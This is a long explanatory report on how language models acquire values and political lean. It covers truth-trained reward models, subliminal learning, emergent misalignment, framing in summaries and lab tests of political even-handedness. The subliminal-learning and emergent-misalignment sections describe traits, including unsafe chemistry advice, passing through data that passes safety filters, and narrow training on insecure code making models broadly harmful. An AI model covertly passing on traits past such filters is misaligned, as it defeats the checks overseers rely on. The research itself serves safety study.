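Even a reward that seems not to depend on taste can favour one political side. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three existing reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

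They then trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, including science questions and simple everyday facts, and three sizes of the open model Pythia. Before training, they removed examples with political content, which made up at most about 2% of any dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning political statements again scored higher. They also checked whether false and right-leaning statements shared superficial features of wording, such as more negations. Such features could explain the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets.

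In the truth-trained models, the left lean was strongest on labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. It was unremarkable on climate change, where one might most expect the left-leaning statements to be more accurate. On taxation, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Accuracy alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the lean.

The lean may instead have come from Pythia, whose pretraining corpus leans left. The later work on Llama and Gemma shows that reward models can keep tendencies from pretraining. Fulay and colleagues could have tested this by training a base model with a different lean on the same facts, but they didn't.

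Later studies have examined the political lean of language models more than that of truth-trained reward models. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that the base versions of three open model families were close to neutral and that instruction tuning moved all three to the left. This result fits the idea that post-training adds a lean, but it doesn't show whether training for truth causes it.

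The same study found that model size had little effect, whereas Fulay and colleagues had usually found a stronger lean in larger reward models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with the positions of German parties and also found a stronger left lean in larger models. The studies used different models and political tests, so the effect of size remains unsettled.

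*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that aligned models will necessarily lean left. Liu and colleagues changed the training examples and produced models that gave almost entirely Republican answers, so a left lean is not technically necessary. At most, it could follow from the aims developers currently choose.

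## How values pass through data that does not state them

In the examples so far, the values that models learned were visible in the training data, such as the refusals in WildChat and the praise in Chinese state news. Two kinds of experiment show that models can also learn values that are not visible in their data. In subliminal learning, one model's preference passes to another through text unrelated to that preference. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad example changes a model's behaviour on many other subjects.

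### A preference learned from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. A researcher gives one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt such as "You love owls". The teacher then continues short lists of numbers, and the researcher discards any reply that contains anything else. Next, the researcher uses supervised fine-tuning to train a second copy of the original model, the student, on these lists without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "owl".

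In Feng and colleagues' own test, the teacher favoured cats and produced about 25,800 lists. One student then named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, but a second did so only 3% of the time. The results differed because training could adjust all of the second student's parameters, while the first used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change to each of the model's matrices to a few directions, in this case one. Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the strongest preference for each set-up, so 87% is closer to a best case than a typical result.

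Fine-tuning on any list of numbers could alter a model's favourite animal, so researchers also train control students on lists from a teacher without the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with teachers that hate the animal. Students of cat-loving teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 42% of answers, and students of cat-hating teachers did so in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The training apparently passed on the importance of cats but not whether the teacher loved or hated them.

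Colour gave a different result. Students whose teacher loved crimson named it as their favourite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students whose teacher hated it. The teacher's attitude to a topic therefore passes to the student in some cases and not in others. This matters for values because, if a teacher that favours autonomy transmitted only the topic, its student might mention autonomy more often without ranking it any higher.

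### The theorem and the shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The main condition is that both models started from the same parameters. This summary of the theorem comes from *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

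Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give a formula that makes "towards" precise. Let Δ be the direction from the shared starting point to the teacher, with length 1, and ε the distance. If training changes the student's parameters by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε (δ · Δ)

Suppose the models have only two parameters, both start at (0, 0), and the teacher has moved to (1, 0). If training moves the student to (0.2, 0.3), the formula gives 0.13 − 0.4 = −0.27, so the student is closer. If it moves the student ten times as far in the same direction, to (2, 3), the formula gives 13 − 4 = 9, so the student is further away than when it started. A step that points even partly towards the teacher therefore brings the student closer if it is small enough.

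The remaining question is why a step on number lists should point towards an owl-loving teacher at all. The simplest case is a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about εJΔ. A training step with learning rate η gives

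δ ≈ ηε JᵀJΔ, so δ · Δ ≈ ηε ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The squared length is zero only if the teacher's preference leaves its number lists unchanged. The shared starting point matters because it makes the same J apply to both the teacher's change and the student's. If the student started from a different point, it would have a different matrix, and the result could be positive or negative.

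The theorem doesn't determine how much any particular answer will change, and real training takes many steps. The effect can be small, as with the student that named cats only 3% of the time. The theorem also concerns a teacher whose parameters have changed, whereas in the standard design only the teacher's system prompt differs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that, in that case, the system prompt acts much like a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, and the student learns to make a similar addition.

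Researchers also disagree about which features of the lists carry the preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three small Pythia models, so much of the effect there came from how often each number appeared. In four OLMo models, it kept only 5% to 36%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers in each reply destroys the signal, which suggests that order also matters, at least in some models.

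### Other tasks, related traits and images

Number lists are an artificial kind of training data, so Egan and colleagues tried seven new tasks. Five used lists of words, such as names or minerals, one used reasoning about everyday questions, and one used news summaries. They used a word filter and a GPT-4.1 judge to remove every reference to the teacher's favourite animal. Every task still produced some transfer. Lists of names transferred the preference for all nine animals tested. With news summaries, the preference for whales transferred at close to 100% while the preference for giraffes did not transfer at all, and nobody has a good explanation for such differences.

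A student can also acquire a preference related to the teacher's instead of the same one. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the log-probability of each of 30 related answers. In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. Compared with a control student, a student trained by a teacher that favoured vermilion gained 10.89 in log-probability for "red" and only 0.16 for "vermilion". The study covered only colours, cities, animals and trees, but if values behave similarly, a teacher that favours autonomy could produce a student that favours privacy, and a test for autonomy alone would miss it.

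Hatami and colleagues extended the design to models that read images. The teacher models counted shapes in a picture and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. Students of a teacher that preferred pandas later picked the panda from pictures of six animals 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for control students, the largest effect they found. When the same teacher chose its numbers with some randomness, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points.

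The students' explanations changed as well. Hatami and colleagues compared explanations in 334 cases where the teacher that preferred pandas and both students had picked the same picture, after removing the animal names from the text. The student trained on that teacher's data was closer to the teacher's wording in 168 cases, and the control student was closer in 71. A student can therefore pick up a teacher's way of explaining choices along with the choices themselves, even if the training data contain no prose.

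Amjith and colleagues used their student models to interpret prompts for an image generator. With a student of a cat-loving teacher, the generator drew cats 16.5 percentage points more often when asked for a loved animal. With a student of a cat-hating teacher, the increase was 7.8 points. Colours and art styles barely changed.

### Safety and a judge's scores

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, studied a trait closer to a value, in this report's sense, than a favourite animal is. Their teacher, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, had learned to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories. They collected its answers to safety questions, kept only those that a GPT-4o filter judged safe, and trained a student on them. On laboratory questions with images, 48.6% of the student's answers were unsafe, compared with 20.3% for the model before this training and 18.3% for a student of an ordinary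 teacher.

Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and an AI research system planned and ran the experiment. The training data also covered the same subject as the test. An answer can pass a safety filter and still leave out a precaution or sound casual about a risk, and the student may have learned from such omissions or from the tone. The result shows that individually acceptable answers can together teach an unacceptable disposition, but it doesn't show that number lists would have done the same.

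In reinforcement learning, the student may never receive the other model's text. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small students write invented syllables or numbers, while a judging model with a favourite animal scored them. They compared students whose judges preferred different animals. In 17 of 48 set-ups, the student's preference moved detectably towards its judge's. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by only about 7%, and the students' actual answers hardly changed.

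Kim and Choi report that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced their students' answers. This suggests that a judge's leanings can reach a model through the judge's scores, even on subjects that seem unrelated to those leanings. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family.

### Whether values can pass between model families

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with independent starting points, which suggested that a shared start was necessary. Tang and colleagues tested this with thousands of training runs on 160-million-parameter Pythia models. They counted the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did.

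| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

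The effect does not strictly require a shared start, since even the smaller shares are well above chance. But without one, it usually almost disappears. These models are also far smaller than commercial ones, and all the preferences were simple.

Stronger transfer between model families seems to require meaningful text. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which teacher models with a preference, for instance for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. Filters removed answers that mentioned the preferred subject, but the preference still passed to models from other families. Researchers later found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the remaining data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that transfer between different models is possible when the questions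 cover a broad range of subjects.

Under this condition, a Llama model trained on arithmetic written by GPT-4o should pick up little or nothing of GPT-4o's hidden preferences. A model can still learn values from text that shows them. GPT-4o's answers about care homes show its emphasis and hedging, and Tülu 3 learned from a great many such answers. Llama models also picked up GPT-3.5's neutrality on immigration without sharing its starting point.

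Within one company, the teacher and student models often share a base model. A developer may train a model, collect its outputs and use them to fine-tune the same base model again, much as DeepSeek did for R1. A developer may also use specialist models to teach a final model built from the same base. The final model then often learns from the specialists' full probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass more consistently this way, and with less training, than through sampled number lists. Such inheritance could contribute to the similarity between one provider's models. A new model with freshly initialised parameters would not inherit preferences through this shared base, but it could still inherit anything visible in the text.

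Limiting how much a model can change during training strengthened subliminal learning in experiments by Feng and colleagues, who had expected it to weaken the effect. Students acquired preferences they otherwise barely picked up when training penalised large parameter changes or used more distinct examples. One possible reason is that these limits favour simple changes, and learning to like cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of lists.

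Tracing the preference back to particular examples is also difficult. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that removing the examples picked out by tracing methods greatly reduced the effect only some of the time. The student's parameters may be more informative than the data. Amjith and colleagues scored 12,688 English words by how strongly a student's parameter changes pointed towards each. The teacher's trait ranked among the top ten words for all 30 students with one of six main traits. This method would be harder to apply to a tendency that no single word describes.

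### Broad change from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues took models that already behaved safely and fine-tuned them on code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. These models come from different companies, so a starting point shared with whoever wrote the code can't explain the effect in both.

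Two control datasets narrow down the cause. Secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough. Insecure code presented as educational material did not produce it either, so the vulnerabilities alone are not enough. The difference was the apparent reason for writing them. A careless or malicious assistant would give code with a hidden flaw to someone who asked for working code, while a helpful one would include the same flaw in a lesson on security. A natural explanation is that training made a careless or malicious assistant more probable in general, along with its other habits. This would resemble what Tice and colleagues found in pretraining, where stories about well-behaved AIs improved a model's choices in situations that the stories did not cover.

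*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the process as an erosion of the model's existing safety training. On this view, the model loses a restraint rather than acquiring a new character. The controls rule out the simplest version, that any fine-tuning erodes the restraint, but harmful examples might still do so. The two explanations are hard to separate by looking only at finished models, because both predict more harmful answers to general questions.

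A third line of work concerns why the change spreads when the training examples require only bad code. Feng and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues obtained a model that misbehaved only in the narrow domain by adding a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. A narrow change is therefore possible, but ordinary training tends to produce a broad one. Penalties of this kind seem able to limit emergent misalignment but also to strengthen subliminal learning.

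Developers often fine-tune models on a narrow task, and they usually check only whether the training examples suit that task. A care-home operator might train an assistant on sales letters that omit the cheaper options. Nobody has tested this case, but Betley and colleagues' results are a reason to test the assistant on questions about medication and inheritance as well as room prices. Their results also suggest that the context of an example can matter as much as its content. If the same letters were labelled as examples of misleading sales practice, the model might learn something quite different from them.

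## What a model chooses to emphasise

A sales letter that leaves out the cheaper options can be accurate in every sentence, and so can a news summary that favours one side. Communication researchers call this selective emphasis framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some parts of a subject and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable than the rest. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the right or what should be done. A writer can make a fact stand out by placing it prominently or repeating it.

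Here are two invented summaries of one council meeting:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close Riverside Pool, which lost £400,000 last year. The saving will pay for eight social workers. About 300 people protested outside.

> About 300 people protested on Tuesday as the council voted to close Riverside Pool, where 900 children a year learn to swim. The nearest other pool is 14 miles away. The council expects to save £400,000 a year.

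Every sentence in both summaries could be true, and neither summary states an opinion. But the one that opens with the vote presents a financial loss as the problem and the closure as the remedy, so it favours careful spending. The one that opens with the protest presents the closure as the problem, so it favours children's access to a local service. Both mention the protest and the £400,000, but in opposite orders. They also omit different facts, as the summary that opens with the vote leaves out the children and the other leaves out the social workers. Entman argues that what a text omits can matter as much as what it includes, because readers are unlikely to weigh a consideration they know little about.

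### Framing in news summaries

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often 27 summarisation systems, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude, frame the news. They compared 15,499 of the systems' summaries of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by people. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed, and the majority decided the label. In one example, the human summary reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while the system's summary describes a "growing scandal" over meat products.

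An expert in linguistics also labelled 320 of the systems' summaries, consulting a second expert in uncertain cases. The experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels, and they judged 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had called "not framed" to be framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi use these two figures to correct the jury's totals. If F is the share of summaries that the jury calls framed, then

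framing rate = 0.778 × F + 0.163 × (1 − F)

For example, if the jury calls 60% of a system's summaries framed, the corrected rate is about 53%.

The human summaries had a rate of about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate for political news, and many also did for health and science. Smaller models often fell below it, but Pastorino and Moosavi suggest this is partly because their summaries were too poor to convey a clear frame.

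The experts labelled only summaries written by models, so the correction may not be accurate for summaries written by people. The label also doesn't record which side a frame favours, so two models with the same rate could favour opposite sides on the pool closure.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with their sources instead. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The study counted a change of framing whenever a summary's label differed from its source's, which is a much narrower test than Entman's definition. The reversal columns show how often a positive source had a negative summary, or vice versa.

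| Model | Reviews: label changed | Reviews: reversed | Interviews: label changed | Interviews: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 2.1% | 21.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 2.6% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 1.6% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 4.0% | 26.2% | 0.8% |

Most changes were to or from neutral. Phi-3-mini's high figure for reviews comes mainly from positive reviews that it summarised neutrally (21.2% of all its review summaries). It turned praise into criticism far less often. Some changes may be labelling errors. If GPT-4o-mini labelled 95% of texts correctly and its errors were independent, nearly 10% of pairs would show a change even if every summary were faithful. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, the published version by Alessa, Somane and colleagues, covers five model families and gives an overall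 figure of 26.42%.

A summary can also be less slanted than its source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) audited 41,331 summaries by the AI tools in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The 13,777 articles came from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning outlets. The summaries were less politically biased and less negative in tone than the articles. This is compatible with Pastorino and Moosavi's result, because a summary of a partisan article can drop the loaded wording and still frame the event, while a BBC article probably has less loaded wording to drop.

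### What models treat as important

A summary also depends on a judgement about which information matters most. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) inferred this judgement from what models left out as the word limit shrank. The researchers had 13 models summarise clinical trial abstracts, sections of papers on computational linguistics and astrophysics, and meeting transcripts at lengths of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. For each kind of document, they compiled 10 to 21 questions, such as what treatment a trial had tested. They split each document's answer to a question into separate claims and calculated the share that a summary supported. If an answer contains six claims and the 50-word summary keeps three, the question scores 0.5.

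The study's topic and the patients' condition scored well even in 10-word summaries of clinical trials. Study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Models from different developers made broadly similar selections, and models from the same family didn't consistently agree more closely with each other.

Eighteen experts rated the importance of the same questions from 1 to 5. Their ratings had an average rank correlation of only 0.24 with the models' selections, and the best model reached 0.35. For instance, all three physicians gave a trial's significant statistical results a 5, while the models' summaries implied a score of 2.5. A doctor deciding whether to trust a finding would therefore want a different short summary from the one these models tend to write.

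The experts didn't always agree with each other either. The average correlation between two experts was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for trials, but only 0.26 for computational linguistics and 0.16 for astrophysics, so no summary could have matched all the experts in those two fields. Still, the models matched the experts only weakly even on meetings and trials, where the experts agreed more. A baseline that assembled summaries at random had a correlation of 0.22 with the experts, almost the same as the models' average. The experts rated questions rather than writing summaries, and they might have made different choices if they had written them.

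Asking a model what it considers important does not reliably predict what it will include in a summary. When the researchers had the models rate the questions directly, the ratings had a correlation of at most 0.56 with the models' own summaries.

### Slant in ordinary writing requests

Many requests have no source text to compare the answer with. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) studied what models write when someone asks for a text about a political issue. They took 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations with chatbots. Each issue had a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining these gives about 2.49 million prompts, and they tested eight models from 2024 on 636,000 of them. A classifier placed each response on a five-point scale, from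 highlighting only good aspects of the issue to only bad ones, or marked it as a refusal.

With neutrally worded prompts, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's responses took the same position on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the position was positive or negative. All eight models took the same position in at least half of their responses on more than 70% of issues. GPT-4o-mini wrote negatively about racism and domestic violence and was usually neutral about the ethics of abortion. It consistently favoured gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, although Americans are divided on both.

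The wording of the issues may explain some of this. "The ethics of abortion" refers to a debate, while "the reduction of carbon emissions" refers to a goal. Someone asked to write a blog post about reducing emissions could easily assume that the post should explain why or how to do it.

The models' defaults were also very similar. On a measure from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), the average difference between two models was never more than 0.02. They differed most on two issues in Chinese politics. Qwen-2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was often neutral about internet restrictions in China and mostly positive about the country's political system, while the other models leaned negative on both.

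For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. They scored each issue from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour. On average, the models' scores differed from the Democrats' by about 0.3 and from the Republicans' by about 0.8. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (−0.04), but the largest model from each family scored about −0.5. The website's users are volunteers, and these 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

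A model's default stance can also affect what it writes when the user asks for a particular view. The more often GPT-4o-mini wrote only positively about an issue by default, the less often it wrote only negatively when the prompt called the issue bad (a correlation of −0.65 across issues).

### Where habits of selection come from

Imitation of examples is the best-supported explanation. Pastorino and Moosavi found that systems fine-tuned on BBC summaries framed less often than their base counterparts, by 8 to 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval). These systems may have learned the plain style of the examples. They may also have learned to write shorter texts, which were somewhat less likely to be framed. The study compared existing systems, so it shows an association but does not isolate the cause. Bhatia and colleagues provide stronger evidence that imitation matters, because they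 fine-tuned the same models on different examples and got different stances.

Rewards could also create such habits. If judges prefer complete answers, a model might learn to list every consideration, which makes each one less prominent. It might learn to begin with the reader's feelings if judges prefer warm answers. Murthy and colleagues found that feedback data can change how much weight a model gives to informativeness or kindness when it chooses a remark about a bad cake. The same training may also affect which facts a model includes in a long answer, but this is a conjecture.

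A model could also learn a template. If many example answers end with advice to consult a professional, the model may end almost any answer that way. Endings are prominent, so this would emphasise caution even where it is hardly relevant. This too is conjecture, although research on Tülu 3 shows that models pick up unplanned habits from fine-tuning data.

How often a topic appears in the source texts doesn't fully explain its prominence in a model's summaries. In the study of salience, only 26% of the clinical trial abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but the models consistently kept this information when it was present. The study does not establish how such priorities arise during training.

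IssueBench cannot identify the cause of a slant either. Röttger and colleagues suggest that models may support same-sex marriage because developers trained them to be fair and kind, not because the training favoured a party, but they can't rule out other explanations. Their suggested cause would resemble the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models trained only on truth.

### Whether emphasis moves readers

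Framing affects people's choices. Entman describes an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. Another of Entman's examples, which concerns values directly, comes from surveys about people with AIDS. Most respondents supported their rights when the question stressed civil liberties, but most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

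For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third, the control group, wrote without help. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had a hidden prompt to argue that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on attitudes were small, with Cohen's *d* of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

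Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who agreed with the assistant, 10% found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave the assistant an opinion, so their experiment tests the effect of a slant, not its origin. The slant was also strong, since 86% of GPT-3's complete-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. A slant that a model acquires in training may be weaker and have less effect.

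Later experiments used other topics and formats, but researchers again chose the AI's slant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a follow-up from March 2026 in which more than 2,500 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer about AI mistakes did not prevent the effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated topics. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy views closer to its stance than those who saw no summary.

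One result concerns changes that the models made themselves. *Chatbots introduce positive bias to review summaries*, an article in the market research trade magazine Quirk's, reports from Alessa and colleagues' published study that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary than after reading the original review. Quirk's attributes this to positive framing. But in the earlier version of the study, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which should make people less keen to buy. The published version tested more models, so the direction of the change may depend on the model or on the reviews that participants read.

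### When a selection counts as a bias

All text selects, and any summary of the pool closure has to put something first, so it can seem unfair to call a particular selection biased. The textbook chapter *Framing Theory* points out that even journalists who only report facts must connect them, which takes interpretation. Entman adds that a report can follow the rules of objective journalism and still leave most readers with an unbalanced view.

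A model has a bias if it tends to depart from some baseline in the same direction, without being asked to, across many prompt wordings and repeated samples. A single summary of a council meeting may open with the protest by chance. But if 90 out of 100 summaries do so when the articles they summarise open with the vote, the model has a bias relative to those articles.

The choice of baseline is a value judgement. If the baseline is the source, a faithful summary of a partisan article counts as unbiased, and a browser that tones the article down has changed its framing. A model compared with the human summaries in *Frame In, Frame Out* can frame half of its political news and still count as normal. Alessa and colleagues treat even coverage of the source as the ideal, and found that 4% to 8% of summaries were noticeably closer to the beginning of the source than to its middle. But reporters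 usually put the most important facts first, so a good summary of a news report should often favour the beginning.

Public opinion doesn't work as a baseline for every issue either. Röttger and colleagues note that 25 of their 212 issues concern crime or hateful ideologies, and that people may well want a model to be consistently negative about these. On contested issues, Entman doubts that anyone could establish which frame is fairest, because the opposing sides would first have to agree on what counts as accurate, fair and complete.

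It therefore makes sense to choose a baseline that suits the reader's purpose and to report it with the result. Physicians' ratings are a reasonable baseline for summaries of clinical trials that doctors will use. Personal advice, such as whether a parent should move into a care home, has no source text and no obvious group of experts. A researcher could compare a model's replies with advice from social workers or from families who have faced the decision, but the same replies might look biased towards safety by one standard and towards independence by the other.

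## What a model presents as contested

A chatbot that gave a balanced answer on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead the user, because large studies have found no link. But if the question were whether the state should execute murderers, a one-sided answer would leave out relevant arguments. A model meant to be neutral therefore has to sort questions into settled and open ones, and give balanced answers only to the open ones. This sorting depends on values as well as facts, because calling a question open means judging that readers ought to consider more than one answer.

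A model first learns which questions to present as contested from its pretraining text. Post-training can then change this, as when Llama models learned GPT-3.5's neutrality on immigration.

### Three criteria for an open question

The simplest criterion for treating a question as contested is whether people disagree about it. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) used this criterion in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* to build a set of "no-consensus" questions for testing models. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no answer had more than 70% of the votes. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats a factual question as contested whenever enough people get it wrong.

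Another criterion is whether informed people can reasonably disagree. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), one trait used in Claude's training is to avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". Under this criterion, the vaccine question stays closed no matter how many people believe in the link. But somebody has to decide who is informed and which disagreements are reasonable. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of reasonable pluralism from the philosopher John Rawls and notes that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

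A third criterion is whether the matter is in active political dispute. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes many of its test topics from the platforms of the major US parties. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts a question as a live American debate if at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This criterion identifies the choices voters face, but a party can make a settled question count as contested by disputing it.

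| Question | Do people disagree? | Can informed people reasonably disagree? | Is it politically live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes, a minority believes they do | No | In some countries |
| Should the state execute murderers? | Yes | Usually yes, though many human-rights advocates say no | In the United States, but hardly in Sweden |
| Should same-sex couples be able to marry? | Yes, but some countries have large majorities for or against | Depends on whether religious objections count as reasonable | Varies by country |
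| Should there be a wealth tax? | Yes | Yes, about both its effects and its aims | In Sweden, among other countries |

The political criterion gives different results in different places. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took most of the issues in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* from Swedish voting guides. Their list includes a wealth tax but not the death penalty, and its harshest proposal on crime is life sentences for teenagers.

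Same-sex marriage is the hardest of the four to classify. Large majorities favour it in some countries and oppose it in others, so the 70% rule would treat it as settled in favour in the first group, settled against in the second, and open only where opinion is more evenly divided. American and Swedish law settled it years ago. People who accept arguments from religious doctrine will think that reasonable people can disagree about it, while those who regard it as a matter of basic equality will see no more reason for balance than on interracial marriage.

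Two numerical rules can also conflict. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans support a policy, and the two groups are the same size. Overall support is 80%, so the question is settled under the 70% rule. But 35% of Republicans oppose the policy, so it is a live debate under the 30% rule. A model that followed the 70% rule would state a conclusion, while one that followed the 30% rule would list arguments.

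Many questions have both settled and open parts. Evidence can show whether executions deter murder, but not whether a murderer deserves to die. A good answer could be firm about the evidence and still present the moral question as disputed. Tests that label the whole topic as contested can't give credit for that distinction.

### Training and testing at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for responses that better match a set of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another lists abortion rights, gun control, political parties, immigration policies and social justice as subjects on which it should not take sides. That trait specifies some contested subjects in advance, while the one about reasonable people leaves the model to identify others. The system prompt on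 Claude.ai asks for similar behaviour, so some of the neutrality users see there comes from an instruction rather than an implicit value.

Anthropic tested the result with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Each pair approaches one subject from opposite sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model had given both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt and the other four with one, so the scores don't reflect differences in training alone.

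A model can score high by serving both sides equally well, even if it never presents the subject as contested. Two passionate essays, one for each party, could get full marks. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses, and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The test also can't show which questions a model treats as contested or settled, because Anthropic chose the topics beforehand.

When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same responses, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. According to an appendix from Anthropic, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one response merely said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Sonnet 4.5 failed such pairs because that response had not done what the user asked.

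OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral wording asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one says that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, graded the responses on five axes:

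- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate viewpoints exist;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

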